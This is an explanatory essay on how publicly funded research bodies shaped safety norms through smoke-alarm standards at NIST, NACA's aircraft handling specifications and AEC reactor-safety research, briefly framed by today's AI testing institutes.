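# How publicly funded research institutions set technical and safety norms for new technologies, from aviation to frontier AI

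## How a research body without legal powers can set a norm

Public research bodies are laboratories, research funders and measurement institutes that get most of their money from the state. Governments created most of them to produce knowledge, for example by collecting wind-tunnel data, running reactor experiments or preparing reference samples for chemists. Few of them can license a product, inspect a factory or fine a company. Even so, engineers, doctors and manufacturers have often followed practices these bodies developed, sometimes before any regulator asked them to.

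The subject is relevant again because governments now fund bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Whether these bodies can set norms for AI, as older ones did for aircraft or encryption, depends on how the older ones gained their influence.

### Norm, standard and regulation

A norm is a shared expectation about how people should do something, whether or not a law requires it. A technical standard is a precise written specification for how to make, measure or test something. A regulation is a rule backed by legal force and penalties. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reproduces World Trade Organization definitions under which compliance is voluntary for standards and mandatory for technical regulations.

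In the United States, the home smoke alarm passed through all three forms in about seven years. Almost nobody owned one in the 1960s. The National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement institute now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began recommending them in 1969, according to NIST's *Driving residential smoke alarm adoption (1970s)*. This was an attempt to start a norm, backed only by the researchers' reputation. Three years later, Hurricane Agnes destroyed thousands of houses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development built 17,000 mobile homes for the relief effort and put an alarm in every one because of the Bureau's advice.

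Advice to install "a smoke alarm" does not specify what counts as one. The Bureau therefore tested prototypes with manufacturers and with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, and in 1974 UL published the first standard, UL 217, which is not binding in itself. NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)* describes the tests added in the standard's latest edition. The alarm must sound for both flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam, but stay silent while two frozen hamburger patties are broiled.

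In June 1976, HUD's federal rules for mobile homes began to require at least one smoke detector. Bukowski's *Investigation of the Effects of Heating and Air Conditioning on the Performance* records that HUD chose the detector's position from tests the Bureau had run in a mobile home. The version in the federal code (HUD, 2025) requires alarms near the living area and kitchen, in every bedroom and at the top of the stairs. Each must be labeled as conforming to UL 217, a private standard that has become part of federal law, or to a related standard for detectors that report to a central panel.

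Many norms never take this path. A release norm, which is an expectation about when researchers should make data, designs or models available and to whom, may persist for decades through habit and professional ethics alone. US policy on standards doesn't cover such norms, because its definition of a standard excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct.

### Who pays, who directs, and what is off limits

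| Kind of body | Who pays | Who directs the work | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house government laboratory (NASA's Ames Research Center) | The parent agency | Agency officials, with a staff of civil servants | Regulate, unless a statute gives it that power |
| National laboratory under a contractor (Los Alamos) | The department that owns the site | The department sets the mission and the contractor manages | Compete with private firms for federal contracts |
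| Other federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC (a defence study centre) | The sponsoring agency | A university, nonprofit or firm, under an agreement with the sponsor | Compete for federal contracts, or manufacture in quantity without legislation |
| Research funder (the US National Institutes of Health) | The legislature | Agency heads, with outside scientists reviewing proposals | Bind researchers who take none of its money |
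| Measurement institute (NIST) | The legislature, with some income from services | A director whom the government appoints | Compel private firms to use its methods |
| Laboratory that several states share (CERN, the European particle physics laboratory) | The member states | A council of their delegates | Do military work or keep its results secret |

The American national laboratories are FFRDCs. Their contracting arrangements date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government originally used contractors because they could recruit the best scientists. Congress kept the arrangement after the war through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The reasoning still holds because, as Gallo (2026) notes in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, contractors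 are mostly exempt from federal limits on pay and hiring. Gallo counts 41 FFRDCs, sponsored by 12 agencies. Twenty-six of the centers are laboratories, 10 produce studies and advice, and 5 help agencies specify and test complex systems.

Federally funded research and development centres are a large part of American public research. The 41 centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, 98.4% of it federal money, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. For comparison, the government's in-house facilities performed $34.5 billion of research in 2022, according to the same agency's *New Survey Shows R&D Performance Within Federal Facilities Totaled $34.5 Billion* (2024).

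*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten federal purchasing rules, allows a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) to see sensitive and proprietary data belonging to the government and its suppliers. In return, the FFRDC must work in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. Industry can tolerate this access because the FFRDC is also banned from competing with firms, so a laboratory that sees a firm's designs will not later bid against it.

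A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) is not independent of the agency that pays for it. The sponsor defines the centre's mission and must review the centre before renewing their agreement, which can run for at most five years at a time. In practice, these relationships last. Gallo notes that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The rules cannot determine whether a long relationship helps a centre stay candid or makes it loyal to its sponsor.

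### Routes by which voluntary work becomes binding

The most direct way for a research body to set a norm is through funding conditions, which are rules that researchers must follow to receive or keep a grant or contract. Every federal research contract includes a simple one. Under *FAR Overhaul*, contractors must deliver scientific and technical reports, and agencies should share the results with the rest of government and the private sector. These terms set a norm for releasing results. In the 1970s, the National Institutes of Health used grant conditions to govern experiments with recombinant DNA. The penalty for breaking a condition is the loss of funds, which is severe for a university but has no effect on a company that pays for its own research.

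Government purchasing has a wider effect on industry. HUD's 17,000 mobile homes created a market for a device that hardly anyone was buying. The practice became routine in computing. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* describes how the Bureau submitted standards for public review and sent them to the Secretary of Commerce, who issued the approved ones for use across the government. A supplier that wants federal customers has to meet these standards, and may well find it cheaper to sell everyone the same product than to make two versions.

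A research body can also set a norm by supplying what everyone in a field needs. Two laboratories cannot compare results unless they measure in the same way, so a measurement institute supplies reference data and reference materials (samples with known properties) and organises studies in which many laboratories test the same sample. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* describes a group that NIST convened in 2020 on rapid tests for microbes in medical products. Its members can help design the reference materials and the comparison studies. Joining is voluntary, but a company that wants customers to trust its measurements has a good reason to take part.

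Test methods also enter law more easily than other standards. The White House budget office tells agencies that mainly empirical methods of measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. This distinction is sound for a unit of length but weaker for the hamburger test, because whoever sets that test is deciding how many nuisance alarms to accept in exchange for an earlier warning. A more sensitive smoke alarm detects fires sooner but also goes off during cooking, and owners then disconnect it.

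Decisions of that kind benefit from a neutral third party that both regulator and regulated trust because it can punish neither. NIST attributes the approval of the new alarm tests partly to its role as an "unbiased source of research" among manufacturers with money at stake. Walter Copan, a former director of NIST, made the same case for standards on disinfection with ultraviolet light. *Ultraviolet Radiation Technologies and Healthcare-Associated Infections* summarises his remarks as saying that the institute brings the parties together and leaves the outcome to them. These are NIST's descriptions of itself, and the other parties might describe its role differently.

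In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff argued that the scientists who advise American regulatory agencies cannot confine themselves to facts, because the questions they receive mix evidence with policy, and that their authority depends on getting others to accept a line between the two. David Guston, writing around 2000, used the term "boundary organisation" for a body that works on that line and answers to both sides, so scientists have to find its work sound and politicians have to find it useful. Such a body is independent if neither side can dictate its results, even though the government pays for it. A company will hand over awkward data only if it believes the data will not reach a prosecutor, and a regulator will rely on the analysis only if the company has not bought it, so a body that seems to serve one side loses the other's cooperation.

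The last route is incorporation by reference, which gives a private standard the force of law. An agency writes a regulation that adopts an existing standard by naming it, as HUD did with UL 217. Section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), such a body must be open to interested parties, let no single interest dominate, follow due process, hear appeals and decide by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. An agency may write its own standard instead if the private one would be unlawful or impractical to use, but it must then report its reasons. NIST's *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2025) collects those explanations.

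A public research body therefore has much of its influence early. By the time an agency names a standard, a private committee has usually settled its content, so the researchers who shape it are those who gave the committee data or sat on it. The Circular encourages federal staff to take part fully in such committees, including by voting.

One drawback of this arrangement is that private organisations hold copyright in many standards, and commenters on the Circular disagreed about whether a standard that has become law should be free for everyone to read. Another is that standards change after agencies adopt them, so the Circular requires agencies to review and update old references.

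### Three questions, and the trouble with the third

Showing that a research body set a norm requires identifying what it produced, how others came to follow it, and what evidence shows that practice changed. For smoke alarms, the first two are fairly clear. The research body produced a recommendation and test data, which spread through a government purchase, a private standard and a federal rule.

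The third is harder, because the norm might have arisen anyway. NIST reports that the share of American homes with an alarm rose from 10% in 1975 to at least 92% in 2000 while fire deaths fell by about half, and gives its own staff much of the credit. *The affordable home smoke alarm, Lyman Blackwell* (Beyler, Lucht and colleagues) centres on an inventor, Blackwell, and an entrepreneur, Duane Pearsall, who set out to make a battery alarm that any household could afford. An insurer's laboratory approved the alarm in 1972, two years before UL 217 existed, and Sears sold it by catalogue for $37.88. The paper names the Bureau's researcher, Richard Bright, as one of nine further contributors. Bright had taken inspiration from a Canadian study of 342 fire deaths, which estimated that smoke detectors would have prevented 41% of them and heat detectors 8%.

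The article honours a prizewinner, so it has its own bias, but it describes two specific contributions by the Bureau. Bright funded research that the first standards relied on, and he chaired the committee that added smoke alarms to the national installation standard. At the time, fire codes did not require home alarms and the existing standard did not allow battery power. Without the Bureau, a cheap alarm would probably still have sold, but the codes would have been less likely to change so soon.

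Even universal adoption would not prove that the norm worked. At least 28 states required detectors by about 1980, yet Fire Engineering's *Why Smoke Detectors Don't Fulfill Great Expectations for Saving Lives* quotes a federal fire official saying in February 1980 that deaths were "still on the upswing". Beyler and colleagues attribute part of the later decline to people smoking less. The mobile homes are also weaker evidence than NIST claims. NIST calls them proof that alarms work because three years of fires there killed no one, but Fire Engineering cites a 1973 UL estimate that about 18,000 households need detectors to save one life a year. At that rate, alarms in 17,000 homes would save about three people in three years. The true figure may be higher, because mobile homes burned more often than other houses, but it is still a small number to use as proof.

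Three narrower kinds of evidence are better. A later rule may copy or cite the body's work, as HUD's rule on where to put the detector drew on the Bureau's tests. People outside the body's reach may have carried on as before, which allows a comparison. Or someone may measure practice against the new expectation, as NIST did for the current alarm tests. In 2004 its researchers burned furniture in real houses and found that the average time to escape a flaming fire had dropped from 17 minutes in the 1970s to three. In 2016 they put older alarms through the proposed new tests, and none passed all of them, so the new standard would require something those alarms did not do. It took effect in June 2024.

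## Aircraft handling: how a US government laboratory turned pilots' opinions into specifications, 1915 to 1943

Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA, in March 1915 to direct the scientific study of flight. American aviation was then well behind that of the European countries at war. NACA reported to the President, and its governing committee of officers, engineers and scientists served without pay and met two or three times a year. In 1917 it set up its own laboratory at Langley Field, a military airfield in Virginia. NACA had no power to license or ground aircraft, but its staff worked out, in pounds, degrees and seconds, what makes an aircraft safe and pleasant to fly. The Army and Navy wrote these requirements into their purchasing specifications.

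### Complaints without numbers

Pilots often agreed that an aircraft handled badly, but this was little help to designers, who had to choose the area of a tail or the shape of an elevator (the hinged surface that raises or lowers the nose). Designers needed to know how much force a control could require before pilots found it too heavy.

In 1904 G. H. Bryan in England worked out mathematically how an aircraft moves after something disturbs it. An aircraft is stable if it tends to return to steady flight without the pilot's help. W. Hewitt Phillips, an engineer who joined Langley in 1940, recalls in NASA's *Journey in Aeronautical Research* that designers rarely used the theory because the calculations were so tedious. They also could not use it to determine how much stability a pilot would want. A stable aircraft resists a change of course whether a gust or the pilot causes it, so too much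 stability makes it hard to manoeuvre.

Langley's staff began measuring aircraft in the air in the summer of 1919. Warner and Norton's *Preliminary Report on Free Flight Tests* examined how far real aircraft departed from the predictions of wind-tunnel models. Two years later, Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen reported that "a pilot does not know a stable from an unstable machine", as Walter Vincenti quotes them in Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?* They added that the pilot was equally happy with either if the forces on the controls were small, so pilots were apparently not judging the property that mathematicians could calculate.

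Vincenti worked for NACA as an engineer from 1940 and later became a historian of technology. In his account, opinion moved firmly towards stability between 1920 and 1935 because the pilot's job had changed. Flights were longer and more tiring, pilots flew blind through cloud, and they had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. By the mid-1930s engineers agreed that an aircraft needed some stability but not too much, and that a fighter and a transport needed different amounts, but this was still not specific enough for a designer to build to.

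### A draft for the DC-4 and a trial on one aircraft

Edward Warner, who had run the 1919 tests with Norton, made the first American attempt to write a full set of handling requirements. In the mid-1930s he was consulting for the Douglas Aircraft Company on the DC-4, a large four-engine airliner. He asked airline pilots, engineers from airlines and manufacturers, and researchers (some of them at NACA) what they wanted from an aircraft and how to test for it. His conclusions went into the DC-4's specification. Warner also sat on NACA's main committee and asked it to test the requirements in flight.

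The job went to Hartley Soulé at Langley. The staff first rewrote the list so that every item referred to something an instrument could record (Soulé 1940, *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes*). Other organisations did not have NACA's instruments, so Soulé also checked whether ordinary cockpit dials were good enough. A manufacturer could then, at least in principle, repeat the tests.

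In autumn 1937 Langley's pilots flew the trial on a Stinson SR-8E, a five-seat, single-engine cabin monoplane. Some of the equipment was improvised. To measure the force on the rudder pedal, the staff fitted a gauge that the Bendix company had developed for car brakes. They pointed a small film camera at the instrument panel, but the hands of the stopwatch were too thin to show in the pictures.

The procedures mostly worked, but the numbers did not. Soulé had warned that most of them were unreliable because nobody had enough data on what counted as satisfactory. The draft required a pull of 60 to 200 pounds for a hard manoeuvre, but the Stinson needed less than 60. The draft also allowed one and a half seconds for the pilot to tilt the nose by five degrees, and the Stinson did it in about a third of that time. The rudder tests were so violent that Soulé recommended rewriting the requirement.

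The draft set two requirements for the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly climbs and loses speed, then dives and regains it. Each cycle had to last at least 40 seconds, and the swings had to shrink to a fifth of their size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were shorter than 40 seconds at all speeds up to 140 miles per hour, and in some conditions the swings grew. Measurements on other aircraft had already shown that, with the engine idling, the period in seconds is about 0.262 times the speed in miles per hour, or 26 seconds at 100 miles per hour. Designers had little control over the period, so a fixed minimum made no sense. More importantly, pilots found the handling of aircraft that oscillated this way satisfactory. Soulé concluded that, for the time being, the amount of damping did not matter.

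### Sixteen aircraft and what pilots thought of them

Testing one aircraft could show that a requirement was wrong but not what it should be, so Robert Gilruth, who had joined Langley in 1937, tested many. By 1941 he had complete results for 16, from light aircraft to the Boeing XB-15, a bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. The Army lent most of them, and private companies later supplied some at the request of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal regulator.

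Each aircraft went through the same procedure. Technicians installed instruments to record the position of the controls, the force on them, and the aircraft's speed, rotation and acceleration. An experienced test pilot then flew a fixed programme of manoeuvres, and Gilruth compared the records with the pilot's opinion. Phillips considers the procedure original for its time, though routine by later standards. The difficult part was finding which of the many measurable quantities correlated with the pilots' opinions.

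Rolling is a good example. Pilots move the ailerons, hinged surfaces near the wingtips, to roll the aircraft into a bank. A single minimum rate of roll in degrees per second would have treated a small fighter and a large bomber alike, so Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* used the ratio pb/2V, where p is the rate of roll in radians per second, b the wingspan and V the airspeed. This ratio gives the angle of the corkscrew path that a wingtip traces through the air. In tests of about 20 aircraft, pilots always disliked those with a value below 0.07, so 0.07 became the minimum. An aircraft with a 40-foot wingspan flying at 300 feet per second (about 205 miles per hour) must roll at 0.07 × 2 × 300 ÷ 40 = 1.05 radians per second, or 60 degrees per second, at least.

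Gilruth also dropped the requirement for the phugoid, a slow oscillation, because its characteristics did not correlate with how well pilots could fly. He dropped spiral stability, the tendency to come out of a gentle turn unaided, because pilots corrected the drift without noticing it. He kept a requirement for a much faster oscillation. On the Lockheed 14 airliner, one of the original 16 aircraft, the elevator and the whole aircraft could rock together in rough air. The new rule required this motion to vanish within one cycle after a pilot deflected and released the elevator.

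Vincenti tells this story at length in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) to argue that engineers generate their own knowledge and do not merely apply science. In his analysis, pilots' opinions had to develop along with the instruments. A test pilot who has flown the same test programme in many aircraft can make comparisons that Norton and Allen's pilots could not make in 1921.

### Stick force per g

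The best-known quantity to come out of this work is stick force per g, the extra pull on the stick, in pounds, that a pilot needs for each increase of 1 in the load factor. The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in straight and level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. When a pilot pulls the stick back to tighten a turn or come out of a dive, the wings produce more lift, so the load factor rises and everything aboard feels heavier.

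A high value makes an aircraft tiring and slow to turn. A low value is dangerous because the pilot can break the wings without much effort. Gilruth therefore set limits in both directions:

- For fighters, the force must be less than 6 pounds per g, since pilots called anything above that heavy.
- For transports and heavy bombers, which do not manoeuvre continually, it must be less than 50 pounds per g.
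- For any aircraft, reaching the highest load factor that the structure allows must take a steady pull of at least 30 pounds.

A fighter with an allowable load factor of 9 reaches that limit after an increase of 8 from level flight. If the pull must total at least 30 pounds, the gradient must be at least 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 pounds per g, which Gilruth rounds to 4. At the upper limit of 6 pounds per g, the same manoeuvre would take 48 pounds. The designer's target is therefore roughly 4 to 6 pounds per g. At 2 pounds per g, a pull of 16 pounds would take the aircraft to its structural limit, which is less than half the force Gilruth allowed for an ordinary landing with a stick.

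The transport's range is much wider. If its structure allows a load factor of 4, the increase over level flight is 3, so the lower limit is 10 pounds per g and the upper limit is 50.

A designer can work towards these figures. Phillips spent part of his early career calculating how flying qualities depend on the position of the centre of gravity, the size of the tail and the design of the control surfaces, all of which a manufacturer decides before building anything.

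### From a report to a condition of purchase

When the US Army invited bids for its first aeroplane in 1907, its handling requirement was that the machine be "at all times under perfect control and equilibrium", but nobody could measure whether an aircraft met that.

The Navy issued a specification for flying qualities in 1942 and the Army Air Forces issued one in 1943, both building on Gilruth's requirements. *Airplane Stability and Control* (Abzug and Larrabee, 2002) describes the services as following NACA's lead. NACA's advice remained voluntary, but a manufacturer that ignored it now risked having its largest customer refuse the aircraft. The housing department's order for mobile homes spread the smoke alarm in the same way, except that the wartime military bought nearly everything the aircraft industry made.

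The arrangement continued in a later military specification, which GlobalSpec's *Flying Qualities of Piloted Airplanes* lists in versions up to the 1990s. The purchaser used it as one basis for deciding whether to accept an aircraft. The specification grades flying qualities by level. At Level 3, for instance, the pilot can still control the aircraft safely, but must work too hard or cannot perform the mission well enough.

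It is harder to show that aircraft became better to fly. Langley tested several fighters early in the war, and Phillips reports that the results for the British Hurricane and Spitfire confirmed most of Gilruth's requirements. Their designers had not worked from his report, so good designers could evidently meet many of these requirements without it. The tests also found that the Hurricane, the Spitfire and the American P-40 and Corsair all had heavy ailerons at high speed, and most of the detailed improvements that followed were aimed at that problem. Langley's engineers also traced the P-40's tendency to swing round on landing to one wing stalling before the other, and a longer tail-wheel strut cured it. These changes improved particular aircraft, but they don't show whether the accident rate fell after the specifications were introduced.

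Around the same time, S. B. Gates at Britain's government-run Royal Aircraft Establishment developed his own criterion based on stick force per g. Researchers would probably have developed the idea without NACA, though Gates also worked at a public laboratory rather than for a manufacturer.

### Why NACA was in a position to do this

Langley was able to turn pilots' opinions into specifications partly because of its equipment. Its flight research hangar held 15 to 20 aircraft of all kinds. It also had test pilots and mechanics, as well as recording instruments that the staff had been improving since NACA's early years. Manufacturers knew their own aircraft well but rarely had the chance to measure a competitor's.

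The variety of aircraft Gilruth tested mattered more than the number of flights, and he relied on the industry's designs for that variety. In a separate project with the Navy, Langley instead fitted a single Brewster scout bomber with a series of different tails and wing angles. Phillips, who ran many of the tests, calls the project an excellent example of a study unsuited to flight research. Each new part took a long time to build and install, the last report came out in 1946, and the results did not necessarily apply to other designs.

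The law also helped, because the Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing air traffic rules. NACA, which had urged Congress to give regulation to that department, remained a research body. A company that lent Langley an aircraft with a bad stall could expect a technical report, but NACA had no power to withdraw the aircraft's certificate. Late in 1932 President Hoover proposed moving NACA into the same department, but Congress rejected the plan. One of NACA's defenders argued, in a document reprinted in NASA's *Model Research*, that its independent status was "largely responsible for its success". This was a partisan claim, but the loans of aircraft are consistent with it.

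The separation was never complete. The Civil Aeronautics Board helped Gilruth obtain aircraft, and by 1940 NACA's committee included the Administrator of Civil Aeronautics, the heads of the Army and Navy air services, and the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The regulator and the main customers knew about the research long before it became a specification, which probably made them readier to use it.

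NACA's record of publication is mixed, though publication is usually given as another reason for its influence. Gilruth finished his text in March 1941. It became NACA Report 755 in 1943, but a government catalogue gives its publication date as 1947. During the war, manufacturers learned of results through conferences and preliminary reports, years before the public did. NACA never published some results. Langley made a detailed study of the BT-9, a trainer that rolled violently and without warning when it stalled, but the data did not yield the simple conclusions that NACA liked to print. Phillips kept a rough draft and consulted it for years.

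### Too close to industry, and late to the jet

The most common criticism of NACA is that it served the manufacturers too well. In the official history, which NASA (2023) hosts online, two sections on 1926 to 1930 are titled "Industry as Client" and "Pleasing Everyone". From 1926, NACA invited manufacturers to Langley every year to see its work and suggest further work. Frank Tichenor, editor of the magazine *Aero Digest*, attacked NACA in 1930 for producing too little fundamental research.

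Warner's position would raise questions today, because he wrote requirements as a paid consultant to Douglas and then asked a public body on whose committee he sat to test them. The test contradicted many of his numbers, which is some reassurance. A subtler problem is that Gilruth took his limits from existing aircraft. He allowed an aircraft to slip sideways by as much as 20 degrees when the pilot used full aileron at low speed. He admitted that this seemed surprisingly high, but too many satisfactory aircraft came close to it for him to set a lower limit. All the aircraft he tested met his rule on sideways force. Standards set this way exclude the worst designs and require little of the rest, which makes them easy for an industry to accept.

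Specifications also become outdated. Gilruth required aircraft to be stable in most conditions of flight. As Vincenti notes in Invention & Technology, engineers later deliberately designed fighters to be unstable so that they would respond faster, and used automatic controls to make them feel stable to the pilot.

NACA's failure on the jet engine was more serious. In the early 1920s it published a study by Edgar Buckingham, a physicist at the Bureau of Standards, who calculated that a jet would burn about four times as much fuel as a propeller engine at 250 miles per hour. The estimate was reasonable for the speeds of the time, but NACA was slow to revisit it as aircraft got faster. Germany flew a jet aircraft in 1939 and Britain in 1941. The first American jet flew in 1942, with engines derived from the British design.

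NACA was not alone in missing the jet engine. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1940, Phillips wrote a thesis on propulsion from exhaust gas that could have led him towards a jet, but his courses had taught him that no metal could withstand the heat. Still, NACA had left engine development largely to manufacturers, who had little reason to replace the product they sold. Langley's great strength was measuring the aircraft that industry and the services brought to it, and no American company had a jet before 1942.

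## Reactor safety in the laboratories of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1947 to 1979

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme, and the AEC took over the wartime bomb laboratories the following January. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also made it responsible for encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and for regulating their safety. Unlike NACA, which could study a dangerous aircraft but had no say over whether it flew, the AEC both funded research on reactor accidents and licensed the reactors, while also having a duty to help the industry grow.

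Contractors ran the laboratories where most of the research took place. In 1969 the AEC employed about 7,200 people and its contractors about 125,000, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor. Researchers at these laboratories found serious gaps in reactor safety, and their data eventually changed the rules, largely because outsiders forced the findings into the open.

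### From distance to containment

In 1947 the AEC formed a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside scientists, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman, to review the hazards of proposed reactors. The committee had very little operating experience to go on. In 1950 it offered a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

R = 0.01 × √P

In the formula R = 0.01 × √P, R is the exclusion radius in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power (heat output) in kilowatts. A research reactor producing 1,000 kilowatts needs a radius of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3 miles, which a government test site can easily provide. A large modern power station produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 3 million kilowatts, to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity. It needs a radius of 0.01 × √3,000,000, or about 17 miles, so nobody could live in an area of about 940 square miles, nearly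 the land area of Rhode Island.

No power company could buy that much land near its customers, and building far away meant paying for long transmission lines. The rule assumed that nothing would contain the radioactivity from a damaged reactor, so designers could shrink the circle by containing it. In the early 1950s General Electric proposed to enclose a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a huge steel sphere, and the committee accepted the sphere as a substitute for distance. Containment buildings of steel or concrete became normal for American power reactors. When the Atomic Energy Commission issued its siting rule in the early 1960s, it was already accepting such safeguards in place of isolation, though it expected future operating experience to provide a better basis for weighing the two.

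The laboratories tested how reactors behaved when they went out of control. Argonne National Laboratory built BORAX-I, a small water-cooled reactor in the Idaho desert, to see whether boiling would shut down a runaway chain reaction. It did so in many tests, because steam slows neutrons less effectively than liquid water and the reaction needs slow neutrons. In July 1954 the researchers deliberately destroyed the reactor by ejecting a control rod at high speed. The fuel melted and a steam explosion tore the reactor apart. The test released about 135 megajoules, well above the researchers' prediction. It supported the idea that water-cooled reactors tend to shut themselves down, but it also showed that a violent accident could be worse than calculated.

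The AEC's best-known accident study, WASH-740, was based on estimates rather than experiments. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, requested it while preparing a law on accident insurance. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a reactor losing its cooling water, emergency cooling and containment could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The study also estimated 43,000 injuries. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the true figure.

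An update in the mid-1960s estimated perhaps 45,000 deaths in the worst case, more than before because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the probability of such an accident, hoping to put the deaths in context. The contractor could say only that a reactor should have a major accident at most once every 500 years, which would allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave a probability so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

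### Why emergency cooling came to matter so much

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing enough heat to melt the core unless water covers it. The fuel sits in long, thin rods clad in a zirconium alloy, which normally stays at about 600°F. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency core cooling system must flood the core again within a minute or so.

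In 1966 reviewers of two large new plants, in Illinois and New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through the steel reactor vessel and then breach the containment building. Containment could no longer guarantee that the radioactivity would stay inside, so public safety depended on preventing the core from melting. An AEC task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory acknowledged the problem in 1967 but expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling. Ergen thought many of the task force's conclusions rested on judgement rather than established fact. The AEC published the task force's report with a press release that did not mention the report's contents.

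The main test of emergency cooling was to be the loss-of-fluid test (LOFT), in which researchers in Idaho would break a pipe on a small, real reactor. In 1967 they planned to begin the nuclear tests in 1971. By 1970 the date had slipped to late 1974, partly because the contractor managed the project poorly and partly because the AEC changed the test's purpose and insisted on strict quality standards for the reactor.

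Safety research was also short of money. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, controlled both safety research and work on the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it consumes. The breeder was the AEC's top civilian priority. Annual spending on the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The White House budget office asked why safety research costs should keep growing if the AEC was already licensing reactors it judged safe. The AEC replied, correctly, that many safety issues remained open, but this was an awkward answer because the AEC also issued the licences.

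### The Idaho and Oak Ridge results

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers ran four preliminary tests on a small rig. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break, then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break. They concluded in a February 1971 report that the emergency water had provided little or no cooling.

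The rig was a poor model of a power station. It had one cooling loop, while commercial reactors had two to four, so the emergency water had fewer routes to the core. But the engineers' computer programs had not predicted the result, and manufacturers relied on such programs to show that full-size systems would work.

Researchers at Oak Ridge found that fuel rods were weaker than manufacturers believed. Rods swell when hot and can block the passages that carry emergency cooling water. Industry tests had put the swelling at no more than 60%, but Oak Ridge found that it could exceed 100%. Manufacturers also said that the rods' cladding would survive up to 2,700°F. Oak Ridge found significant embrittlement after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water hits it, leaving a heap of fuel that water cannot cool.

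The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet and at first withheld them even from the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* published the story on 26 May 1971. By then the Idaho researchers had dismantled the rig to build a better one, and eight of the twelve people supporting the LOFT programme faced dismissal for lack of funds.

An internal task force under Stephen Hanauer, an adviser to the AEC's director of regulation, was reviewing the computer programs but could not agree on how far to trust them. On 1 June Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, specialists on the regulatory staff, warned the task force that the programs did not provide "a clear basis for licensing". On 19 June, before the review was finished, the AEC announced interim criteria. The calculated temperature of the cladding could not exceed 2,300°F in an accident, and no more than 1% of the cladding could react with water or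 steam. A few plants would have to reduce their power, including two reactors in Florida by an estimated 7 or 8%.

Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons. More than 50 plant applications were waiting, several regions were short of electricity, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder. In the same month, the AEC cancelled the Oak Ridge fuel-rod experiments. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, protested that "no one really knows what will happen" to a core that loses its coolant.

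### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

The dispute might have stayed inside the AEC if a few people in Massachusetts had not objected to a local power station. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, joined Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others in the Union of Concerned Scientists. In July 1971 the group published a report on the Idaho tests, which made the national television news. When its members visited Oak Ridge in November, they were surprised to find that the AEC's experts largely shared their doubts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) gives an account sympathetic to the group.

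In December a licensing board reviewing the Indian Point 2 reactor in New York told the AEC that it had serious questions about the interim criteria. To avoid the same argument at every plant, the AEC moved the issue to a national hearing, which opened in January 1972. AEC employees made up the hearing board, as Ford and Kendall (1974) note in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and a coalition of 60 citizens' groups. Ford and a lawyer, Myron Cherry, questioned witnesses for the coalition. The coalition could not subpoena documents, but the AEC released many internal memos after the coalition threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

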